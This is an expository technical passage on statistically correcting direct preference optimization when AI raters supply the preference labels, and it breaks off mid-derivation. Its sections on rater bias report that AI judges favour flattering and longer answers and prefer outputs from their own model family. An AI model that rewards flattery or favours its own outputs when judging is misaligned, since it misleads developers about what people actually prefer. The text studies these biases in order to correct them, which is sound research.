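# Statistical correction of preference learning from biased AI feedback

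## Preference learning with human and AI labels

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus and then, in supervised fine-tuning, to imitate good example answers. In the last stage, preference learning, an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the chosen one more likely. Human annotators are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use another language model, called an AI rater (many papers say "LLM judge"), to compare responses. An AI rater can label many more pairs for the same money, but it differs systematically from human annotators, for instance by favouring longer answers. Statistical correction changes the training objective so that a model trained mostly on AI labels still learns what humans prefer.

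### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a label. The human label $Z$ is 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Because annotators disagree, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) treats human preference as a probability $g(x, y_1, y_2)$, averaged over the population of annotators. If $g = 0.7$, seven in ten annotators would prefer the first response, and each label is one draw from that population.

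Most methods then assume that a hidden score explains these probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each response a reward $r(x, y)$ and sets

$$g(x, y_1, y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A reward difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 about 0.95. The probabilities depend only on reward differences, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change them.

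The older way to use this model, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs $r(x, y)$, by choosing its parameters to make the observed labels as likely as possible. They then train the policy, meaning the language model itself seen as a distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses, to solve

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

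Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The second step is the more computationally demanding one. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the usual reinforcement learning algorithm needs a "critic" network in addition to the policy and the reward model.

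### From the reward to the DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalized problem has an exact solution. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{W(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $W(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. A line of algebra turns the objective above into $\beta \log W(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum: the reference policy, tilted towards high reward.

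Nobody can compute $W(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \big[ \log W(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big].$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $W(x)$ cancels. Any policy $\pi$ therefore implies a reward difference between the two responses, its margin:

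$$m = \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right].$$

The policy implies a probability $\sigma(m)$ that a human picks the first response, and DPO adjusts the policy to make the recorded labels likely under these probabilities. In effect, the policy also serves as the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this loses no generality under mild assumptions, because every reward function has a policy that represents it, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

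The loss constrains only the margin. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a margin can move in the right direction while both responses lose probability, so a better fit to the preferences does not by itself show that the generated text has improved.

### The loss is linear in the label

Papers usually write the DPO loss for a winner and a loser. For correcting labels it helps to keep the label in the formula. If $Z = 1$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, which equals $\log(1 + e^m) - m$. If $Z = 0$, it is $-\log \sigma(-m) = \log(1 + e^m)$. One expression covers both cases:

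$$\ell(m, Z) = \log(1 + e^m) - Z \cdot m.$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a binary classifier. *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen et al., 2026), a paper on image generators, rewrites DPO in the same way before correcting it. The loss is linear in the label, which appears only once, multiplied by the margin.

Averaging over annotators replaces $Z$ with its mean, $g$, so the expected loss on a pair is $\log(1 + e^m) - g \cdot m$, whose slope in $m$ is $\sigma(m) - g$. The slope is zero when $m = \log\frac{g}{1 - g}$, the log-odds of the human preference. Wills and colleagues prove more generally that, among all functions of a prompt and two responses, only the log-odds minimize the expected loss. DPO therefore fits preference probabilities, not just the order of the two responses.

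Swapping one label for another also has a simple effect. If an AI rater supplies a label $\hat Z$ where a human would have supplied $Z$, the loss changes by

$$\ell(m, \hat Z) - \ell(m, Z) = (Z - \hat Z) \cdot m.$$

The logarithm cancels, so the distortion that AI labels cause in the training loss depends only on the average product of the label error and the margin.

For example, let $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose the reference policy gives the two responses log-probabilities of −45 and −48, while the policy in training gives them −42 and −50. The first log-probability has risen by 3 and the second has fallen by 2, so $m = 0.1 \times (3 + 2) = 0.5$ and $\sigma(m) \approx 0.62$. Since $\log(1 + e^{0.5}) \approx 0.974$, the loss is 0.474 if the annotator picked the first response and 0.974 if the annotator picked the second, a difference equal to the margin $m$.

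If $g = 0.7$, the expected loss at $m = 0.5$ is $0.974 - 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.624$. Its slope there is $0.622 - 0.7 = -0.078$, so training raises the margin until it reaches $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. The policy's odds of writing the first response rather than the second are then about 4,800 times those of the reference policy, because the log-odds rise by the margin divided by $\beta = 0.1$, or about 8.5. A fairly mild majority among annotators can therefore produce a large shift in the model. If an AI rater picked the first response 90% of the time, the expected loss at $m = 0.5$ would be 0.524 instead of 0.624, a difference of $0.2 \times 0.5$, as the identity requires.

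The formula does not require $Z$ to be 0 or 1. With a label of $q = 0.8$, the loss is 0.8 times the loss for "first response wins" plus 0.2 times the loss with the label flipped. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes this mixture as conservative DPO. It proposes a different loss that scales each pair's gradient by how far the label is from one half, so near-ties have almost no effect. That loss is not linear in the label, so a correction that relies on linearity would not carry over to it unchanged.

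### When no reward fits

The Bradley-Terry model can fail in ways that more training data or a larger network cannot fix. Suppose humans prefer response A to B with probability 0.8, and B to C with probability 0.8. Each preference has odds of 4 to 1. Bradley-Terry multiplies these odds, so it predicts that humans prefer A to C at 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. If they prefer A to C only 85% of the time, no assignment of rewards reproduces all three probabilities, even though all three are consistent with the ranking A, B, C. Wills and colleagues show that a reward function exists exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. They also show that, under some boundedness assumptions, violations of this condition set a lower bound on the loss that any DPO-trained policy can reach, whatever its capacity.

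Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximizes the probability that a human prefers the policy's response to one from a fixed comparison policy, minus the same kind of KL penalty. IPO uses the preference probability directly, without converting it into a reward.

The IPO paper drops Bradley-Terry mainly because of how it handles near-certain preferences, and less because of cyclic ones. If one response always wins, Bradley-Terry can represent this only with an infinite reward difference, and DPO then drives the loser's probability to zero however large the penalty. This happens easily with little data, because a response that 80% of people prefer may well win every one of the few recorded comparisons. If the reference policy splits evenly between two responses and the first always wins, DPO gives the first a probability of 1 at any penalty.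 IPO gives it a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, where $\tau$ is the penalty weight. This is 0.62 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.99 at $\tau = 0.1$, so the penalty still limits how far the policy moves. The paper's evidence for IPO consists of proofs and toy problems with three or four possible responses, and it leaves language models to future work.

The IPO objective is an average of preference probabilities, so it is also linear in them. Label errors shift the objective by their average over the responses the policy would write.

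### Where AI labels come from

Training on AI preference labels began with Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using any human labels for harm. They used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and generated 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness with a language model. For each harmlessness comparison, the model was given a conversation, two candidate responses marked (A) and (B), and a principle in plain English, such as a request to choose the less harmful response. The researchers drew the principle at random from a list of 16 (the "constitution") and placed a few worked examples at the start of the prompt. They then fitted one preference model to the human and AI comparisons and ran reinforcement learning against it. This method is called reinforcement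 learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

Bai and colleagues took the probabilities the rater assigned to "(A)" and "(B)", scaled them to sum to one, and used the result as the training target. This target is a soft label, which can be any number between 0 and 1, whereas a hard label is either 0 or 1. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, and they suspected that this was because the rater's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that it was right on about 70% of the comparisons to which it gave 70%. Because the loss is linear in the label, a hard label drawn at random with probability 0.7 gives the same expected loss as the soft label 0.7, only with more noise. Rounding 0.7 up to 1 changes the expected loss and makes the target an infinite margin.

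The rater's probabilities were poorly calibrated when it reasoned aloud before choosing. The reasoning usually committed it to one option, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues clamped them to between 40 and 60%, which worked better than clamping them to between 20 and 80%. By the log-odds formula, the tighter clamp caps the target reward difference for any pair at $\log 1.5$, about 0.41. This was a practical fix, but it did not use human labels to measure the rater's overconfidence.

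In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared AI labels with human labels on the same task, which Constitutional AI had not done. Their prompt had four parts: instructions, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate responses, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=". They normalized the model's probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2". Because the order of the candidates affected the model's preferences, especially in smaller models, they ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

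On summarization, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model to the fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, and preferred the human-feedback model to that baseline 73% of the time. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and evaluators preferred the two models about equally when comparing them directly. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of the AI-feedback model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-feedback model. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

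AI labels may still need correction despite these results. The study covers only three tasks and one family of raters, and average win rates can be equal even if the AI rater errs on some kinds of pair and makes up for it on others. Lee and colleagues also tried the obvious step of combining human and AI feedback. They saw no improvement over human feedback alone, though they thought other set-ups might show one.

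AI labels have since become routine. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that training pipelines increasingly replace or supplement human feedback with AI evaluators. Soft labels have spread along with AI labels. According to *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), they usually come from an AI rater's probabilities, the averaged votes of several annotators, or the scores of an existing reward model, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a preference probability. Pham and colleagues also let the model being trained label pairs itself, using its current margin. Lee and colleagues tested a method without pairs, in which the rater scores single responses from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. The corrections that follow mostly concern labels on pairs.

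### The data and the notation

Xia and colleagues set up the problem in a form that fits most of the methods. There are $n$ human-labelled pairs of responses and a larger number $N$ of AI-labelled pairs. The human label $Z$ is 1 with probability $g$. The AI label $\hat Z$ is 1 when the AI rater prefers the first response, which happens with probability $\tilde g(x, y_1, y_2)$. The rater is biased wherever $\tilde g$ differs from $g$. The bias is systematic if the difference follows features of the prompt or the responses, such as their length or order. Random label noise is the simpler case in which labels flip at random, at the same rate on every pair.

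The rater can easily label the $n$ human-labelled pairs as well, giving each pair both $Z$ and $\hat Z$. The rater's error is directly observable only on these pairs. The two sets of responses may come from different models. For example, a developer might take the human labels from a public dataset and have the rater label new responses from the developer's own model. The rater's error on the first set then need not match its error on the second.

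Bias is defined by comparing probabilities, so a rater's rate of agreement with human labels, the figure papers most often report, can be misleading. Suppose a pair has $g = 0.7$. A rater with $\tilde g = 0.7$ has no bias on this pair, but its label matches an independently drawn human label only 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). A rater that always picks the first response has $\tilde g = 1$ and matches 70% of the time. The second rater agrees more often but is a worse source of training labels for DPO, because fitting its labels requires an unlimited margin, while the human preference corresponds to a margin of 0.85.

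## How a rater's bias becomes the model's objective

If an AI rater gives all the labels, the expected DPO loss on a pair is $\log(1 + e^m) - \tilde g \cdot m$. This is the human-label loss with $\tilde g$ in place of $g$, so its minimum lies at the log-odds of the rater's preference. With unlimited labels and a policy flexible enough to fit them, training arrives at the margin

$$m = \log\frac{\tilde g}{1 - \tilde g} = \log\frac{g}{1 - g} + b, \qquad b = \log\frac{\tilde g}{1 - \tilde g} - \log\frac{g}{1 - g}.$$

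Human labels alone would give a reward gap of $\log\frac{g}{1-g}$. The extra term $b$ is the rater's bias in log-odds, and nothing in the loss can separate it from the human part.

More AI labels make the fitted margin more precise without moving it towards the human one. Suppose humans are indifferent between a short and a long answer, so $g = 0.5$, and the rater picks the long one 70% of the time. The estimated preference for the long answer has a standard error of about 0.046 with 100 AI labels on such pairs, and about 0.005 with 10,000. Both estimates centre on 0.7, which is 0.2 too high. Six human labels have a standard error of about 0.2, so they are roughly as accurate on these pairs as a very large number of AI labels. If the rater instead picked the long answer 52% of the time, it would take about 625 human labels to match the accuracy of that many AI labels.

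### Amplification by the KL penalty

In this example the reward gap should be zero, but it is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this gap multiplies the reference policy's odds of writing the favoured answer by about 4,800, when the correct factor is 1. For any $\beta$ the factor is $(0.7/0.3)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 5 at $\beta = 0.5$. The table shows the same calculation for other raters, always on pairs where humans are indifferent.

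| Rater picks the long answer | Reward gap | Change in odds, β = 0.5 | Change in odds, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.3 | 58 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 5.4 | 4,800 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 16 | 1,000,000 |

Developers do use small penalties. Lee and colleagues set $\beta = 0.05$ in their reinforcement learning runs, and their objective also multiplies the reward by $1 - \beta$. At the optimum of that objective, a reward gap of 0.85 would change the odds by a factor of about ten million. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and Lee and colleagues chose their final checkpoints partly by reading sample outputs. The factor therefore shows in which direction and how strongly the objective pushes the model, but it does not predict the finished model.

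Raising the penalty coefficient $\beta$ weakens the effect of the bias $b$, but it weakens the effect of real preferences by the same proportion, because $\beta$ divides the whole margin, including $b$. No setting of $\beta$ therefore removes the bias and keeps the real preferences.

The bias can also reverse the preference of most humans. Suppose the rater adds 0.85 to the log-odds of the longer answer on every pair. If 60% of humans prefer the shorter answer, the log-odds for the longer one are −0.41 among humans and +0.44 for the rater, so the rater picks the longer answer 61% of the time. This reversal happens on every pair where the human majority for the shorter answer is below 70%.

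### Pooling human and AI labels

An obvious remedy is to add the available human labels to the training set. Because the loss is linear in the label, pooling produces an average of the two preferences. If a share $\rho$ of the labels on a given kind of pair comes from humans, the expected loss is that of a single annotator with preference probability

$$\rho\, g + (1 - \rho)\, \tilde g.$$

With 1,000 human labels and 9,000 AI labels, the target in the example is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.68$, and the reward gap falls only from 0.85 to 0.75. Collecting another 90,000 AI labels raises the target to 0.698, which undoes most of the correction from the human labels.

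Weighting the human labels more heavily reduces the bias, which disappears only when the AI labels have no weight. Pham and colleagues describe a naive loss that adds the average over human-labelled pairs to the average over AI-labelled pairs, so each source gets half the weight regardless of its size. In the example, the target becomes 0.6, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the odds still change by a factor of 58. Pooling can still help when human labels are very scarce, because a small bias may do less harm than the sampling noise it replaces.

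Lee and colleagues tried to combine the two kinds of feedback without success, which fits this account, though weakly. On summarization, the policy trained with both beat the fine-tuned baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels only, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that collecting much more AI feedback than human feedback might work better. By the formula above, that would reduce the variance but also move the target closer to the rater's preference.

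### Random label noise does less damage

Now suppose the labels are wrong at random. Each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair. Then

$$\tilde g = (1 - \varepsilon)\, g + \varepsilon\,(1 - g), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde g - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\left(g - \tfrac12\right).$$

With 40% of labels flipped, a human preference of 0.9 becomes 0.58, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.20 to 0.32. But as long as fewer than half the labels flip, $\tilde g$ stays on the same side of one half as $g$, so the better response still gets the higher reward. Where humans are indifferent, the noisy labels split evenly.

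For mild preferences, flipping 40% of labels has about the same effect as making $\beta$ five times as large, so the policy stays closer to the reference. A developer can partly compensate by lowering $\beta$, or by changing the loss if the flip rate is known. The noise also makes the signal a fifth as strong, so detecting it takes roughly 25 times as many labels. AI labels are cheap enough that this may be affordable, but collecting more labels does not remove a systematic bias.

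*ABC-Align* (2026) compares random noise with systematic bias in a simulation. Each response has 20 numerical features, and the true reward is a weighted sum of them. Human annotators judge by this reward plus random noise. The AI "teacher" judges without noise, but the researchers shift its reward weights in a random direction. The annotators' noise averages out over many pairs, while the teacher's labels consistently follow the shifted reward.

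A rater's rate of agreement with human labels does not show whether its errors are systematic or random. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed, and a rater's linear reward has a weight vector 45 degrees from the correct one. The two rewards disagree on a quarter of pairs, so the rater matches noiseless human labels 75% of the time. A rater that has the correct reward but flips a quarter of its labels at random also matches them 75% of the time. With unlimited labels, training on the second rater recovers the correct ranking of responses, while training on the first recovers the ranking given by its incorrect reward.

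Some errors fall between these cases. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which labels flip more often on pairs with high values of a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features were normally distributed, the fitted reward kept its direction, as it does under random flips. This result may not hold for skewed features, and response length is usually skewed.

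### Position bias in current raters

Position bias is a tendency to pick whichever response comes first, or second, in the prompt. Lee and colleagues measured it on summaries by having raters from Google's 2023 PaLM 2 family label each pair in both orders. The largest rater picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, and 94% of those picks were for the first position. The smallest did so on 56% of pairs, nearly always picking the second.

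In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 21 newer raters. They collected over 410,000 judgments on three public datasets with human labels (Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM), with the responses shown in both orders. The estimated order effects still varied substantially in size and sign between raters, so a developer cannot use a correction measured on a different rater.

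The harm from position bias depends on how the developer orders the responses. Suppose being shown first adds 1 to a response's log-odds of being chosen, and the rater would otherwise favour response A by 1. The rater then picks A 88% of the time when A comes first and 50% when A comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 69%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.80 instead of 1. The averaged labels understate the preference but cannot reverse it, so with balanced ordering, position bias behaves much like random noise.

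Unbalanced ordering is more dangerous. If a pipeline always shows the newer model's answer first, position bias becomes a bias for or against the newer model. PandaLM's original display order, for example, was one-sided. When Cai and colleagues kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons for five order-sensitive raters, a model that ignored display order predicted human preferences much worse.

### Length, style and flattery

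Balancing the order of responses does not correct biases related to their content. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured such biases in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* using pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote each response to make it longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, then rewrote it again to produce a matching plain version. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the human majority's judgments with those of four reward models and three AI raters (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

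Averaged over the five features, the models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The AI raters chose the flattering response about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for humans. This bias is similar to, but somewhat stronger than, the one in the worked example. If two responses differed only in flattery, a model trained on such labels would fit a reward gap of 1.1 to 1.7 between them, while the human gap is about zero.

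However, a strong preference is not always a bias. The models chose the list-formatted response 89.5% of the time, but the human judges also preferred lists, and the reward models disagreed with the judges on only about 15% of those pairs. The 39.4% figure comes from deliberately constructed pairs, so it is not an estimate of how often raters err on ordinary data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, whose labels they treat as human choices. When only one response had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. The reward models' own preferences are much stronger, partly because a model always chooses the response with the higher reward, however small the gap. A reward model that fits 65.5% exactly gives lists a reward gap of 0.64, so it ranks the list higher every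 time if nothing else separates two responses. If a developer uses this model as a rater and records hard labels instead of its probabilities, the next model has a far larger gap to fit.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary responses instead of constructed ones. Its benchmark contains 2,205 pairs in seven languages. Fifteen annotators recorded a preference or a tie on each of five criteria, and their roughly 11,000 judgments were compared with those of twelve AI raters. Ten of the twelve favoured longer responses more often than the annotators did.

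### Preference for a rater's own outputs

Self-preference is harder to measure than position or length bias, because a rater's own answers may really be better. Mikhailov and colleagues compared each rater's verdicts on responses from its own model family with those of humans and unrelated raters. Raters showed self-preference in nine of the twelve pairings with a response model from their own family, especially on naturalness and overall quality.

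*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference against a standard set by three other language models. This method scales easily, but it cannot detect preferences that all the models share and humans lack. The paper also links self-preference to the style of the responses and to the data used in the rater's later training. Self-preference matters most when a developer trains a model on responses from the rater's own family, because it then systematically rewards that source over others.

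### How far raters agree with people

In *PRIMEAPE*, the best of the twelve raters, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time. GPT-5 matched it 65.6% of the time, and the weakest rater 25.7%. A baseline that always gave the most common human verdict would have scored 66.0%, because annotators called most pairs a tie on safety and truthfulness. The raters compare better with this baseline on a measure that gives each possible verdict equal weight, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.4 and the baseline 28.3. All twelve raters date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may agree with people more often.

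Two common precautions helped little. A majority vote of the five best raters reached 68.2%, no better than the best one alone. Shared biases would explain this, since voting cancels only independent errors. Asking raters to explain their verdicts did not consistently improve agreement either, and their explanations often supported verdicts that humans rejected.

The gap between raters and people also varies with the prompt. After removing the order effects, Cai and colleagues combined the 21 raters' judgments into a consensus score for each of the 20 models in Chatbot Arena. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that these scores were proportional to human ones on the 828 non-English prompts. When the researchers recomputed the consensus from those prompts alone, the mismatch disappeared. An error rate measured mostly on English prompts can therefore be wrong for other languages.

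### What the human labels measure

All of these comparisons treat the human label as correct, but people also disagree and have biases. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that annotators agree on 73 to 77% of summary pairs, and note that their rater's 78% compares well. The comparison favours the rater, because they computed its figure only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident. The maximum possible agreement is also higher than 77%, because a rater that always picks the majority's favourite matches individual labels more often than a second annotator does. If every pair had the same preference probability and annotators agreed 75% of the time, such a rater would match about 85% of labels.

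Human evaluators appear to reward length too. In the same study, adjusting for length lowered the summarization win rates from 71% to 59% for AI feedback and from 73% to 61% for human feedback. The adjustment is rough, since longer summaries may also contain more useful information.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can push many annotators in the same direction on certain prompts. The resulting error is systematic, so a larger dataset does not reliably remove it. In the paper's example, the preference probability shifts from 0.50 to 0.53. According to the table above, even this small shift would multiply the policy's odds by 3.3 at $\beta = 0.1$.

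The "human target" of a correction is therefore $g$ as a particular group of annotators expresses it under particular instructions. Even a perfect correction reproduces their biases along with their judgment. Moreover, $g$ does not measure whether an answer is good. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of answers to clinical cases, the preferred answers were systematically longer, and answers with higher Bradley-Terry scores tended to do worse on safety-critical ratings.

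The way a developer records human labels also changes the target. *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators called 13.8% of pairs a tie on overall quality and 42.7% a tie on relevance. On tied pairs, there is no human preference to offset the rater's bias, so the bias alone decides the label. Suppose 30% of annotators call a pair a tie and 80% of the rest prefer the first response. Dropping the ties gives $g = 0.8$ and a reward gap of 1.39, while counting each tie as half a vote lowers these to 0.71 and 0.90. Majority voting has the opposite effect. If 70% of people prefer a response, a panel of three will choose it 78% of the time, which raises the gap from 0.85 to 1.29. A rater that reproduced individual preferences exactly would look biased when compared with the panel's labels, and correcting it would train the model towards stronger preferences than people hold.

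## Corrections that assume a pattern of error and use no human labels

A developer who knew exactly how often labels flip could correct for the flips without collecting any human labels. Several training losses use this idea. Most were designed for careless human annotators, but the algebra applies equally to an AI rater's label $\hat Z$, provided the rater's errors follow the assumed pattern.

### Label smoothing shrinks preferences twice

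In the simplest case, every label flips with the same known probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$. Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (2023), the mixture loss mentioned earlier, weights the recorded label by $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite label by $\varepsilon$. This is ordinary DPO with the softened label $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\hat Z$. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$, a label of 1 becomes 0.6 and a label of 0 becomes 0.4.

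Softening does prevent one kind of overfitting, because it gives each pair a finite target margin. But the flips have already pulled the average label towards one half, and softening pulls it further in the same direction. The fitted preference probability is

$$\tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)^2\left(g - \tfrac12\right).$$

In the earlier example, where $g = 0.9$ and 40% of labels flip, smoothing lowers the fitted probability from 0.58 to 0.516 and the reward gap from 0.32 to 0.06.

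### Robust DPO

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the sign of the second term. They subtract the loss for the opposite label and rescale:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(m, \hat Z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m, \hat Z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(m, 1-\hat Z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Substituting $\ell(m, Z) = \log(1+e^m) - Z \cdot m$ shows what this does. The two logarithms combine with total weight $(1-\varepsilon-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon) = 1$, and the label terms combine to $(1-\varepsilon)\hat Z - \varepsilon(1-\hat Z) = \hat Z - \varepsilon$. Therefore

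$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(m, \hat Z) = \log(1+e^m) - \frac{\hat Z - \varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\cdot m.$$

Robust DPO is ordinary DPO with the label $z$ replaced by $(z-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the labels 1 and 0 become 3 and −2. The recorded label is right 60% of the time, so the corrected label averages $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times (-2) = 1$ when the true label is 1, and $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times (-2) = 0$ when the true label is 0. The corrected label therefore equals the true label on average, whatever the margin.

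| Loss, with ε = 0.4 | Label 1 becomes | Label 0 becomes | Fitted probability if g = 0.9 | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.516 | 0.06 |
| Robust DPO | 3 | −2 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

The cancellation happens only across pairs. On a single pair with a corrected label of 3, the slope of the loss is $\sigma(m) - 3$, which never reaches zero, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight that DPO gives each pair's gradient. At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ the weight then lies between 2 and 3 instead of between 0 and 1, which strengthens the updates from both correct and flipped labels. The correct labels outweigh the flipped ones if the policy generalizes across many similar pairs, but a policy that memorizes each pair would follow the flipped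 labels too.

The correction also adds variance. When the true label is 1, the corrected label has a variance of 6, whereas the variance of a human label is at most 0.25. The paper points out that omitting the division by $1-2\varepsilon$ keeps the variance of the loss bounded and does not move the minimum. However, it also shrinks the signal to a fifth of its size, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same.

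This cost appears in the paper's main theorem, which bounds the suboptimality gap, meaning the difference in expected human reward between the best policy and the learned one. With $N$ noisy labels, the gap is with high probability at most of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters in the policy, $\kappa$ measures how poorly the reference policy's responses cover the features that matter, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the margins the policy can reach. To reach a given gap, robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as DPO needs with noise-free labels. The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

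The theorem assumes that Bradley-Terry holds, that the learner knows $\varepsilon$, and that the policy is log-linear, meaning its log-probabilities are a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalizing constant. Retraining only the last layer of a language model would fit this description. The sampled responses must also vary in every feature direction. Otherwise, there is a second term that shrinks only with the fourth root of $N$. When a neural network is trained in full, the paper's bound on the parameter error does not go to zero as the number of labels grows.

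Assuming the wrong flip rate leaves a bias. If the true rate is $\varepsilon$ and the developer assumes $\hat\varepsilon$, robust DPO multiplies the distance of $g$ from one half by $(1-2\varepsilon)/(1-2\hat\varepsilon)$. Assuming 30% when the true rate is 20% turns a human preference of 0.7 into 0.8, and a preference of 0.9 into 1.1, which no finite margin can fit.

In the paper's first experiment, the researchers knew the error rate because they had flipped 40% of the labels themselves. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs ranked by a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO scored 0.99 on the classifier, the same as DPO on clean labels. On the noisy labels, DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. When the researchers instead trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.94 with the robust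 loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with no correction, so smoothing helped here, unlike with DPO.

The researchers did not know the noise rate for real dialogue data, so they tried four values and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With Llama-2-7B as the model and GPT-4 as the evaluator, robust DPO improved the win rate by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

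### Correcting the prediction instead of the label

The same assumption also leads to a bounded loss. If the policy implies that humans choose the first response with probability $\sigma(m)$, then random flips make the recorded label 1 with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon(1-\sigma(m))$. A developer can fit this adjusted probability to the labels and leave the labels unchanged. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, arrive at such a loss. With the margin $m$ measured in favour of the recorded winner, it is

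$$-\log\frac{e^m + a}{e^m + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

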